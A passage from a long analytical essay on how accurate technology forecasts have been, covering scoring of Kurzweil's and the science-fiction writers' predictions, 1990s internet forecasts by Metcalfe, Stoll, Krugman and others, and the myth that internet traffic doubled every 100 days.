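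The blogger Dan Luu scored a third list in 2022, Wikipedia's summary of Kurzweil's predictions. He chose it because the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86% figure. Luu counted a prediction as right only if it came true as written, and four of the 59 he could rate (7%) did.

| Scorer | Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or a few years late | 86% |
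| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% therefore score different sets of predictions. More than half the entries on the Wikipedia list were for 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers found the 2019 predictions much less accurate than those for 2009. Luu's score is a fair reply to Diamandis, who chose the list, but it overstates how far Kurzweil inflated his own score. Armstrong's 30% to 42% is a better comparison because it covers the same book and the same year.

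### Three predictions under different rules

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 both neural networks (programs that learn from examples) and genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by trial and selection) would be in wide use. By then, neural networks were running speech recognition and translation for huge numbers of people, but genetic algorithms remained a specialist tool. Luu marked the prediction wrong because it required both, so Kurzweil got no credit for the part about neural networks, one of the most valuable things he got right. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that people in 1999 would have dismissed even that part.

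Luu's rule makes sense, though, because if one correct part were enough, a forecaster could guarantee success by adding more guesses. Another item on the list had people using computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and only the book-sized ones came true. The rule also has a large effect on scores. Suppose each of a forecaster's predictions has three independent parts, and each part has a 70% chance of coming true. A scorer who marks the parts separately will give this forecaster about 70%, and one who requires all three to be right will give about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

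Marking parts of a prediction separately can also give a forecaster credit for saying that little will change. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two predictions. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so the passage scored 50%.

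Kurzweil also predicted computer displays that project images directly onto the eyes. He counted this as correct because some military units used such displays and a few companies sold them, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Luu marked a similar entry, about displays built into eyeglasses, as wrong. Pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a few users were enough, the prediction had come true before Kurzweil made it. This suggests that a scorer can reasonably forgive a late date or a wrong detail, but can't test a forecast by using a reading that was already true when it was made.

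### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The people in these studies were famous as futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people famous for something else, so he commissioned Arb Research to score the predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, made in essays, interviews and other nonfiction. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) described the results as not great but not terrible.

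The Arb team searched about a third of the three men's nonfiction and had contractors score the hundreds of predictions found there. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the counts for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages. The table also shows the percentages if all of these count as wrong, and separates predictions about technology itself from those about its effects on the economy or culture.

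| Writer | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Right, counting them as wrong | Technology itself | Economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 35% | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 40% | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 28% | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than at predicting its consequences. Asimov's 73% comes from only 15 predictions, but Clarke's record shows the same pattern over far more. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on wide reading rather than a count, also suggests that futurists judge feasibility fairly well, are too optimistic about dates, and show little ability to foresee social consequences.

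The scorers also rated how difficult each prediction was, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something with no trend behind it. Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

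These scores depend on considerable judgment. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and the Arb team originally marked this correct. After a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post, the team's data collector changed it to ambiguous, and the reader replied that it was a complete miss. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer later used a language model to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. On the 10 predictions that matched ones in Arb's data, the model gave the same score as Arb on 7, and it was generally harsher. With that much disagreement, the three-point gap between Asimov and Clarke is not meaningful, though Heinlein's failure on the hard predictions is too large to be explained by differences in scoring.

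### Subject, time horizon and method

Studies that pool many forecasts can show which kinds tend to come true. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field. He suggested that by 1967 computing and communications equipment had been getting better and cheaper for long enough that forecasters could extend the trend.

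Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar difference. Ten senior Army scientists scored the accuracy of 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecasts came from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

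Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts leniently. They counted a technology if any developed country had built and tested a working system by 2020, even if no army had adopted it, so the scores cover capability only. They also left out statements too vague to assess. They could not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they acknowledge is a serious gap. Kott and Perconti, then the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide spending on long-term research, which is their laboratory's work. The difference between information and physical technology is more convincing than the overall score, because the same judges applied the same lenient rules to both.

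Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found much lower success rates in 2013. By Kott and Perconti's account of the study, 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead did. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A five-year forecast could therefore be off by a year and a half and a 20-year forecast by six years, so the long forecasts did worse even with a much wider margin.

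The rule about dates helps explain why 14% and 76% can both be valid results. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a weapon for 2020 and engineers had it working by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as right, since the weapon existed by 2020. The 30% rule would count it as wrong, because the weapon arrived nearly eight years before the margin began.

Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, while asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. They concluded that expert judgment is better for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods for predicting when.

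### Why some forecasters did better

Kurzweil also relied on trends, often with poor results because, according to Luu, he looked at the shape of a curve without studying what produced it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rise in the United States at about 0.2 years a year. Much of the faster growth elsewhere came from poorer countries catching up, which could not continue once they had caught up.

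Luu found the same fault in other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. He scored 10%, the highest of any futurist whose predictions were definite enough to score. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. Luu found that the poor forecasters tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject, knew most of those subjects superficially, and remembered their successes better than their failures.

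By contrast, the good forecasters knew their subjects in depth and examined their own mistakes. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004. Luu scored them at about 50% when judged as written, and between 7 and 8 out of 9 when judged on direction. Yegge thought this was too generous. Luu also admired the Microsoft executives who wrote internal memos about the internet in the 1990s, though the memos contained too few dates to score.

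The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the futurists on Wikipedia's list did well, so Luu picked the good forecasters from memory, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. People remember experts who were right. Plenty of others may have known just as much and been wrong, and Luu names one, Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who saw no chance of the iPhone winning significant market share. Luu responds that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge was predicting computing, mostly five to ten years ahead, and the larger studies found that both the subject and the short horizon make forecasting easier, which probably explains some of his advantage over the futurists.

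Luu's criticism of the poor forecasters has better support. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people answering precise questions about politics and economics, and also found that those who relied on one big idea did worse than those who dug into the details of each question.

### What would count as a good score?

Karnofsky called the record of the three science fiction writers "fine". He was impressed that Asimov got about half of his predictions right, given that they were detailed, far from obvious and often made 50 years ahead. He admitted that there is no clear benchmark, and invited readers to look at the predictions and judge for themselves.

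Yes-or-no predictions are easy to compare with chance. In a 1981 study that Kott and Perconti describe, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do that well only about 5% of the time. The chance of correctly guessing that people will read books on their phones can't be calculated this way, because there are countless other things that people might do. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions like Kurzweil's. That is surely true if chance means making up statements at random, but people can do better than that without a futurist.

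Comparing predictions with what other informed people expected at the time would be more useful, but Muehlhauser lacked that information for Kahn and Wiener. Arb's difficulty ratings tried to estimate those expectations afterwards, but scorers who know how things turned out may find the successes more obvious than they were. Without this comparison, a high score can reflect caution. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, and Luu explains that Caplan mostly waits for someone to say something rash and takes the other side.

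Some people defend Kurzweil by arguing that even a low score is respectable for such bold predictions. Luu replies that the predictions that came true were not the bold ones. Kurzweil's successes on the list included continued economic growth and the wide use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999. Luu's reply is strong, but it depends partly on the strict scoring rule, under which the prediction about neural networks failed.

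Luu also accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Karnofsky dropped the near misses, compared "true or weakly true" with "false or weakly false", and counted as predictions some statements that Luu finds too vague to be wrong. These choices raise the scores, but Luu's correction goes too far in one place. In Armstrong's exercise for 2019, about 12% of all ratings were "true". Luu instead averages the ratings for each statement, and only 3 of the 105 statements come out as true. Averaging pulls disputed statements towards the middle of the scale, so it also reduces the share that come out as false, to 32 statements, or 30%, although 52% of the ratings were "false". Quoting only the fall from 12% to 3% makes Kurzweil look worse than the full results do.

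Their disagreement matters because Karnofsky wants to defend long-range thinking about AI. He has argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and people often answer that nobody can foresee anything so far ahead. He replies that the science fiction writers made little effort and still got a fair number of things right. Forecasters of transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports, and trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty. He thinks people should take the possibility seriously even if these forecasters are only as good as Asimov.

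Luu doubts that the extra effort has improved the forecasts. In one of the reports that Karnofsky relies on, the estimated chance of transformative AI varies from 34% to 88% depending on how cheap computation becomes, and Luu objects that the assumption about cost came from someone who was not a computer hardware expert. A detailed model can make a guess look more certain than it is. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, John Wentworth suggested that institutional forecasts might even be worse than the science fiction writers', because the people making them want to look respectable. Arb's data collector answered that the writers had wanted to be entertaining, which could also make forecasts less accurate.

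Karnofsky needs to show only that a forecast shouldn't be dismissed just because it is about something decades away. The scores support this, since thoughtful people have been right often enough about what technology would be able to do decades later. Luu has a stronger case about plans that depend on a particular date or a particular effect on society, because forecasters have done worse at predicting both. Most of the successful predictions were about things like satellites, phones and office computers, which are a doubtful reference class for the claim that a single technology will transform all of human life within a century. The closest predictions to that claim in these lists may be the utopias that Luu marked wrong.

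## Predictions about the internet, 1993 to 2000

According to Quartz, about 14 million people used the internet in 1993, most of them at universities and research institutes, and about 361 million used it by 2000. Much of the growth came from the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that Tim Berners-Lee had designed in 1990 so that researchers could share documents. In 1993 Marc Andreessen, a student at the University of Illinois, helped write Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures and was easy for newcomers to use. Over the next few years, commentators' predictions ranged from the network's collapse to the end of government power over it. People now remember the doubters for a sentence or two each, but several of the reasons they gave were good.

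### Metcalfe and the collapse of 1996

In his column for the trade magazine *InfoWorld* on 4 December 1995, Bob Metcalfe predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Metcalfe had invented Ethernet, the standard method of wiring nearby computers together. Elon University, which keeps a database of early internet forecasts, counts eleven reasons in the column, at least one of them a joke about pornography. Metcalfe thought that investors would panic at the losses, that advertisers would stay away because nobody could measure the audience, and that online trade would stall because each payment cost 50 cents or more to process. He also expected security breaches to drive businesses onto private networks, and local telephone monopolies to leave homes with slow connections.

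Metcalfe worried most about capacity. Providers charged a flat monthly fee, so a customer who spent twice as long online added to their costs but not to their revenue. He argued that such a business could not pay for the new lines it needed to grow. He told WebServer (1997) that once a provider has sold someone a connection, it benefits if that person does not use it. America Online (AOL), the largest American provider, soon ran into this problem. After it switched to a flat fee in December 1996, customers stayed connected for so long that others got busy signals for weeks.

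The internet slowed down but did not collapse, largely because it had no centre that could fail. In *Was Bob a year too early?*, Bradner (1997) pointed out that it was a collection of separate providers, any of which could fail without bringing down the rest. But he also saw a growing shortage of fibre-optic cable, doubted that fast enough switching equipment would be available, and thought the crunch Metcalfe had predicted might simply be a year late. Instead, investors paid for far more cable than anyone needed, and many of the companies that laid it later went bankrupt.

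Metcalfe's column did not define a collapse, and his later definitions were far apart. By July 1996 he was counting any outage in which more than 50,000 people lost access for more than an hour (England, 1996, *Metcalfes "imminent death of the internet" prediction*). By April 1997 his test was a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours of access, 20,000 times the July minimum. AOL's service had failed for 19 hours in August 1996, when it had 6.2 million customers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits gigalapse*. Those customers lost 118 million hours of access, or about an eighth of a gigalapse. The internet therefore did collapse in 1996 by the July definition, but it hardly could have by the April one, because all 37 million North Americans who had recently tried the internet, according to a survey cited in Metcalfe's column, would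 have had to lose access for 27 hours.

Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. At a web conference in California in April 1997, he offered to eat a slice of a cake decorated to look like it, but the audience booed. He then tore up the printed page, blended it with water and ate the pulp, as The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015) recounts. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) apologised to network engineers but said he stood by his story. He later predicted another collapse, for 2000, according to Caslon Analytics' *Internet Meltdown*.

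The network engineer Kent England replied on a mailing list, NANOG (1997), and scored Metcalfe's predictions four out of ten. He gave credit for those about investors, digital money, advertising and telephone monopolies, although he had just written that the one about advertising "doesn't seem to be true". He marked the predictions about security and privacy as wrong, and did not expect either kind of breach later. Both became common, and in 2013 hackers reached all three billion Yahoo accounts. Metcalfe was right that these problems would come, but people put up with far more trouble than he expected.

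### What Stoll got wrong and right

Clifford Stoll, a Berkeley astronomer known for catching a computer hacker, published "The Internet? Bah!" in *Newsweek* in February 1995. He had been online for two decades and had enjoyed it. In the essay he made many separate claims, arguing against people who expected the internet to transform schools, shops and government. People now cite the essay as a prediction that the internet would fail. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* introduces it with a quotation about hardware and software topping out in the mid-1990s that does not appear in the reprinted text.

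Clifford Stoll was wrong about commerce. He mocked the idea that people would buy books, newspapers and airline tickets online, arguing that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. In his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, he wrote that video on demand would "remain a dream" and that his telephone would not merge with his computer. According to Elon University, he also told *Computerworld* that managers would not put everyone's desktop computer on the internet.

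Most of these errors came from treating the internet's faults in 1995 as permanent. Stoll had searched the web for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and spent 15 minutes sorting through hundreds of files, including a biography by an eighth grader and a game that did not work. His complaint about search tools was fair at the time, but better ones arrived within a few years.

Stoll did better at predicting how people would behave. As he warned, the internet filled up with unreliable material, and people used it for harassment and anonymous threats. "When most everyone shouts, few listen," he wrote. Some optimists missed this, including John Allen, who told Canadian television in 1993 that a group's own sense of community would restrain people who could post anonymously. Tait (2016), in *25 years on, here are the worst ever predictions about the internet*, compares Allen's forecast with an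 Australian study in which 76% of women under 30 had experienced abuse or harassment online. Stoll was also right that CD-ROMs would not replace competent teachers.

Other claims by Stoll still looked right ten years later. He doubted that working from home would replace offices, and relatively few people worked from home until the pandemic of 2020. He called reading a book on a computer an unpleasant chore, and most readers seem to have agreed until Amazon brought out the Kindle in 2007. His claim that no online database would replace the daily newspaper also held up until about then. Stoll later called the essay a "howler", which is fair for the parts about shopping but too harsh for the rest.

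### Krugman, Metcalfe's law and the fax machine

Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, judged that only about a third of the innovations Kahn and Wiener had listed as "very likely" by 2000 had happened, mainly in information processing. Information technology employed no more than 3% or 4% of American workers, so he concluded that people were living in an age of technological disappointment. He predicted that the growth of the internet would "slow drastically" and that by 2005 or so its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's.

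His reason was a flaw in Metcalfe's law, named after the same Bob Metcalfe. In a network of n people, each person can connect with n − 1 others, and each connection joins two people, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections. Doubling the membership roughly quadruples the connections, from 45 for ten people to 190 for twenty and 780 for forty. If every connection is worth the same, the network's value grows with the square of its membership, and joining becomes more attractive as the network grows.

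Krugman's objection to Metcalfe's law, that "most people have nothing to say to each other", is sound. A network of a million people has about 500 billion possible connections, but if each person wants to reach only 50 others, only 25 million of those connections are useful. Doubling the membership then only doubles the number of useful connections. In 2006 the researchers Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued for a similar correction, under which a network's value grows only a little faster than its membership.

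But this does not imply that growth would slow. In the example, a newcomer has 50 people worth reaching however big the network gets, and as it grows, more of those 50 are already on it. Many people also went online to read, shop or look things up, which did not require having anything to say to other members.

The number of internet users grew by about 59% a year from 1993 to 2000, then by about 19% a year until 2010, when nearly two billion people were online. Percentage growth did slow drastically, as it does on any S-curve. But the internet gained about 50 million users a year in the earlier period and about 160 million a year in the later one, which suggests that people were not running out of reasons to join.

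Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine is a consequence forecast and harder to score. He at first remembered writing it for a *New York Times Magazine* feature set in 2098. Snopes traced it to his 1998 article in the business magazine *Red Herring*, and he replied that he had been trying to be provocative "and got it wrong". In a later newsletter he again admitted that he had been wrong to predict the internet would peter out, but maintained that its economic effect had been disappointing. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* similarly gives his forecast about growth "a total zero" but calls the one about the economy "completely defensible", because productivity has grown more slowly in the age of the internet.

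That defence is weaker than it sounds. Krugman gave 2005 as his date, and American productivity had grown unusually fast in the ten years before that. Other causes may have held productivity back since then, so the slower growth does not show that the internet contributed little. Official figures also largely leave out the value of free services such as search and maps.

Krugman also predicted in the article that productivity growth would drop sharply in 1998 and that inflation would exceed 3% in 1999, but neither happened. Econlib's *Me and Simon vs* (2010) describes his predictions as mostly wrong. His warning that raw materials would run short again within twenty years was more accurate, since oil and food prices soared in 2007 and 2008.

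### The enthusiasts

Microsoft came late to the web. When Andreessen and others founded Netscape in 1994 to sell a browser, Microsoft "didn't even know what a web browser was, really", according to a Netscape founder quoted in The 1995 Blog's *25 years on Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave memo* (2020). In May 1995, Gates told his executives in a memo, *The Internet Tidal Wave* (Gates, 1995), that the internet was the most important development since the IBM PC of 1981 and mattered to every part of their business. He was right, but the memo was also partly a plan. Gates wrote that Microsoft had to match and beat Netscape's products, and the company could help bring that about by including its own browser with Windows. Microsoft overtook Netscape within about four years, and the US government sued it over its methods.

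His colleague Nathan Myhrvold had written a memo in 1993 called "Road Kill on the Information Highway". The title referred to established businesses that he expected cheap computing and fast networks to overwhelm. Many of them did suffer, but a forecast like this can't be scored strictly without names and dates.

Gates and Myhrvold worked together on *The Road Ahead*, published in November 1995. It describes a "wallet PC", a pocket computer that would handle messages, show maps, store photographs and find its owner's position by satellite. Apple released the iPhone twelve years later. Gates also expected viewers to watch programmes whenever they liked. He thought cable and telephone companies would lead the way, but Netflix did. The first edition treated the internet as an early step towards a grander "information highway", and Gates had to revise the book heavily a year later.

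Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab, predicted in *Being Digital* (1995) that people would read a personalised electronic newspaper. Social media feeds fit this prediction fairly well. Around the same time, he guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000, and expected that more of them would use the internet for entertainment that year than watch the television networks. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) also quotes his idea that putting the knowledge of 30 million retired Americans online "could close the generation gap with a few keystrokes".

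John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, correctly predicted that the internet would become the main carrier of information and that floppy disks and CD-ROMs would disappear. In his "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" (1996), he also told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and no effective means of enforcement. He wrote it in protest at an American law that restricted indecent material online. Barlow's side won when the Supreme Court, itself part of a government, struck down those restrictions in 1997. China went on to block much of the foreign web, and the European Union now fines internet companies billions of euros.

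In *The Death of Distance* (1997), Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, predicted that distance would stop determining the cost of communication. A video call to another continent now costs no more than one to the next street. She also expected location to stop being central to most business decisions. Americans now do about a quarter of their paid working days from home, but technology companies still cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area, even though rents there are among the highest in the country.

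| Forecast | Kind | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates: the internet will matter to all of Microsoft's business | Consequence | Right | Right |
| Gates: a pocket computer will handle messages, maps and photographs | Capability | Right | Right |
| Gates: people will watch programmes on demand | Adoption | Right | Right |
| Myhrvold: cheap computing and networks will overwhelm established businesses | Consequence | Too vague | Right |
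| Negroponte: software will assemble a personal newspaper | Capability | Right | Right |
| Negroponte: a billion people online by 2000 | Adoption | Wrong | Right |
| Negroponte: the internet beats network television by 2000 | Adoption | Wrong | Right |
| Barlow: the internet becomes the main carrier of information | Adoption | Right | Right |
| Barlow: governments cannot rule the internet | Consequence | Wrong | Wrong |
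| Cairncross: distance stops determining the cost of communication | Capability | Right | Right |
| Cairncross: location stops being central to most business decisions | Consequence | Wrong | Partly right |

The capability forecasts did best, as they did for the science fiction writers. The adoption forecasts failed only where Negroponte gave a date. Gates's forecast about consequences succeeded, but it concerned a company he ran, while Barlow and Cairncross were predicting how governments and whole economies would respond. We can't calculate a reliable success rate from eleven famous forecasts, since people remember *The Road Ahead* partly because of the wallet PC.

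### Online shopping and newspapers

Some forecasts of how many people would be online by 2000 were too high, and others were too low. In 1994 Vinton Cerf, who helped to design the internet, predicted 300 million users, close to the actual 361 million. Negroponte's prediction of a billion was nearly three times too high, and the world reached that number in about 2005. The research firm IDC predicted 200 million web users, which was too low. Forecasts of how much people would buy online consistently expected the growth too early.

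Dave Chalk, an industry expert quoted by Book and Frontani, predicted in the mid-1990s that 5% of all retail purchases would be online by the end of the decade. The US Census Bureau's figures, rounded here, give the actual share.

| Year | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9% |
| 2005 | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 4.5% |
| 2012 | 5% |
| 2015 | 7% |
| 2019 | 11% |
| 2025 | 16% |

In 2000 the share was less than a fifth of what Chalk had forecast, and it did not reach 5% until 2012. His forecast counts as right only if the scoring is lenient about the date. By 2025 the share was more than three times his figure, so without its date the forecast might look too cautious. Forecasters with more data also expected growth too soon. In 1999 the research firm Forrester predicted that American online retail sales would reach $184 billion in 2004. The Census Bureau counted about $70 billion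 that year, and sales did not pass $184 billion until 2011. Forrester probably included travel bookings, which the Census figures leave out, so its real error was somewhat smaller.

Online shopping probably spread much more slowly than browsing because it required secure payment, warehouses, delivery vans and some trust in the seller, while looking at a web page cost a new user almost nothing. The measured trend was also an unreliable guide. The online share grew by about 23% a year from 2000 to 2005. Extending that rate would have given a forecast of 19% for 2015, but the actual share was about 7%.

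Some forecasters did not make clear what they were counting. IDC expected between $150 billion and $200 billion of "Internet commerce" in 2000. Metcalfe complained, in a column reposted in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory* (Khare, 1996), that this included sales that began online and finished elsewhere. American online retail came to about $28 billion in 2000, but the Census Bureau's total for all electronic sales was about $1 trillion, because businesses had long sent one another orders over private data links. IDC's forecast was therefore much too high or much too low, depending on which sales are counted.

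Stoll quoted Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy newspapers over the internet and answered, "Uh, sure." His doubt seemed justified for ten years. Weekday circulation of American daily papers fell only from about 58 million in 1995 to 53 million in 2005, when their advertising revenue reached a record of about $49 billion. But by 2020 that revenue had fallen below $10 billion, and by 2022 circulation was about 21 million, even counting digital subscriptions. Stoll and Negroponte had argued about whether people would read on a screen, but the papers lost their advertising first, as advertisers of jobs, cars and flats moved to websites that charged little or nothing.

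### What a fairer sample shows

Tait begins a list of the worst internet predictions with Stoll's and points out that *Newsweek* itself gave up print 17 years later. Tait doesn't mention that the magazine had returned to print in 2014, two years before the list appeared.

The largest attempt at a fairer sample is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which contains more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates compiled it in 2003 with funding from Elon and Pew Research. They spent a month identifying 200 prominent internet figures, then eight months searching books, newspapers and magazines, and recorded any prediction they found. The year before, Book and Frontani had studied 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, many of them from *The New York Times* and *Wired*.

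In the smaller study, most of the forecasters were enthusiasts, and the doubters were most often journalists writing about those enthusiasts. The forecasters were good at imagining what people would do online but poor at working out who would make money from it. Online shopping was the most common forecast. Hardly anyone expected advertising to become important, and the only forecast about junk e-mail was that it would be a nuisance controlled by users' own software. Nobody predicted the boom in parcel delivery or the fall in companies' long-distance telephone bills. Many expected buyers to deal directly with producers. Only the technology writer Esther Dyson predicted that people would still want middlemen, and companies such as Amazon have since grown enormous as middlemen.

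Neither collection gives a success rate. Anderson's team thought it was too soon to judge most of the statements, and Book and Frontani considered most of theirs too vague to measure. They still concluded that the successful predictions "far outweigh" what the forecasters missed, but they couldn't show this without scoring the sample. In 2002 they also declared Stoll wrong about newspapers, although daily circulation had fallen only about 5% since his essay.

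The samples can't show what experts in general believed. Anderson's team started with people who were prominent because of the internet, and Elon University acknowledges that Gates and Negroponte are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. Someone who thought in 1993 that the internet was unimportant probably wrote about something else. Many of the statements also repeat ideas already circulating at the time, so the 4,200 statements represent far fewer independent guesses. Elon and Pew later asked experts directly what they expected by 2020, which at least put the same questions to every participant.

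## Internet traffic, power demand and the telecom crash

By 2001 American telecom companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could fill, although Metcalfe had expected the internet to run out of capacity. Many had raised the money with the help of the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. This was nearly true in 1995 and 1996, but executives, officials and journalists were still repeating it in 2000, when traffic was doubling about once a year.

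### Where the 100 days came from

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation paid for the internet's American backbone, the long-distance lines that join local networks. Its engineers measured about 16 terabytes of traffic a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes, or a few hundred hours of high-definition video). Then web browsers and flat monthly fees brought in the general public. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, estimated in *Internet growth myths* that the backbones were carrying about 1,500 terabytes a month by the end of 1996. By these figures, traffic grew about 90-fold in two years, doubling every 112 days.

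UUNET, one of the largest backbone providers and a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, kept repeating the number after the growth had slowed. Dreazen's 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traces its first formal appearance to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. In April 1998 the number appeared twice in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*. One passage credits UUNET, and *Words Matter*, a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, shows that the other cites a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power.

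Inktomi had used no data from after 1996, so the department was describing a growth spurt that had ended more than a year earlier. The Associated Press began its story on the report with the 100-day doubling time and attributed it to the government, so newspaper readers could not have known that the figure came from a company that sold bandwidth.

In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that fibre supply therefore could not meet demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book the same year that traffic was doubling every 90 days. Two years later he told Dreazen that the markets had been wrong to believe the doubling would go on forever.

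WorldCom's defence was that the figure described the capacity of UUNET's network, not the traffic on it. This is partly true. In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) notes that O'Dell told a conference in May 2000 that UUNET's capacity was doubling every four months. At the end of that year O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling only yearly. But in September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that "Internet usage" had doubled every three months for five years, which is plainly a claim about traffic.

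Capacity is a poor guide to traffic because a company can add as much capacity as its investors will pay for. Even careful network managers add it faster than traffic grows. Using figures published by the Swiss academic network SWITCH, Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that traffic on its line to the United States grew by 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. People want pages to load at once, which requires a line that is mostly idle.

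Many engineers knew the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked subscribers to the mailing list what they had believed at the time. Newcomers at small companies had often taken the claim seriously because their own traffic was growing very fast. Veterans at large companies had concluded by the late 1990s that it was wrong, but did not say so publicly. Some did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and at least one had found the claim useful for getting internal funding.

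AT&T's managers had the same incentive. They had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, and near the end of 2000 they called Odlyzko in to explain why he said it was only doubling. He convinced them, and many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was gaining market share. But the belief that it was losing share had helped the managers get bigger budgets.

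### How Coffman and Odlyzko measured the traffic

After 1994, the backbone companies kept most of their traffic figures private. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) therefore estimated the traffic at the end of 1997 in several ways and compared the results.

They started with home users as a check. About 20 million accounts were each online for 25 hours (90,000 seconds) a month, and downloaded about 5,000 bits a second while connected. There are eight bits in a byte:

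20,000,000 × 90,000 × 5,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,100 terabytes a month

Offices had more computers than homes did, so the total had to be at least 2,000.

Next, Coffman and Odlyzko estimated total traffic from the public exchange points, where providers hand traffic to one another. These carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that half of all traffic never left its own provider's network, and that 40% of the rest went through private exchanges. That left 30% of all traffic for the public exchanges (0.5 × 0.6), which implies a total of 4,000 terabytes a month (1,200 ÷ 0.3). Finally, they used a report from the telephone company MCI that it carried 170 terabytes a week, or about 740 a month. If MCI had between 20% and 30% of the backbone traffic, as people in the industry thought, the total was between 2,500 and 3,700 terabytes a month.

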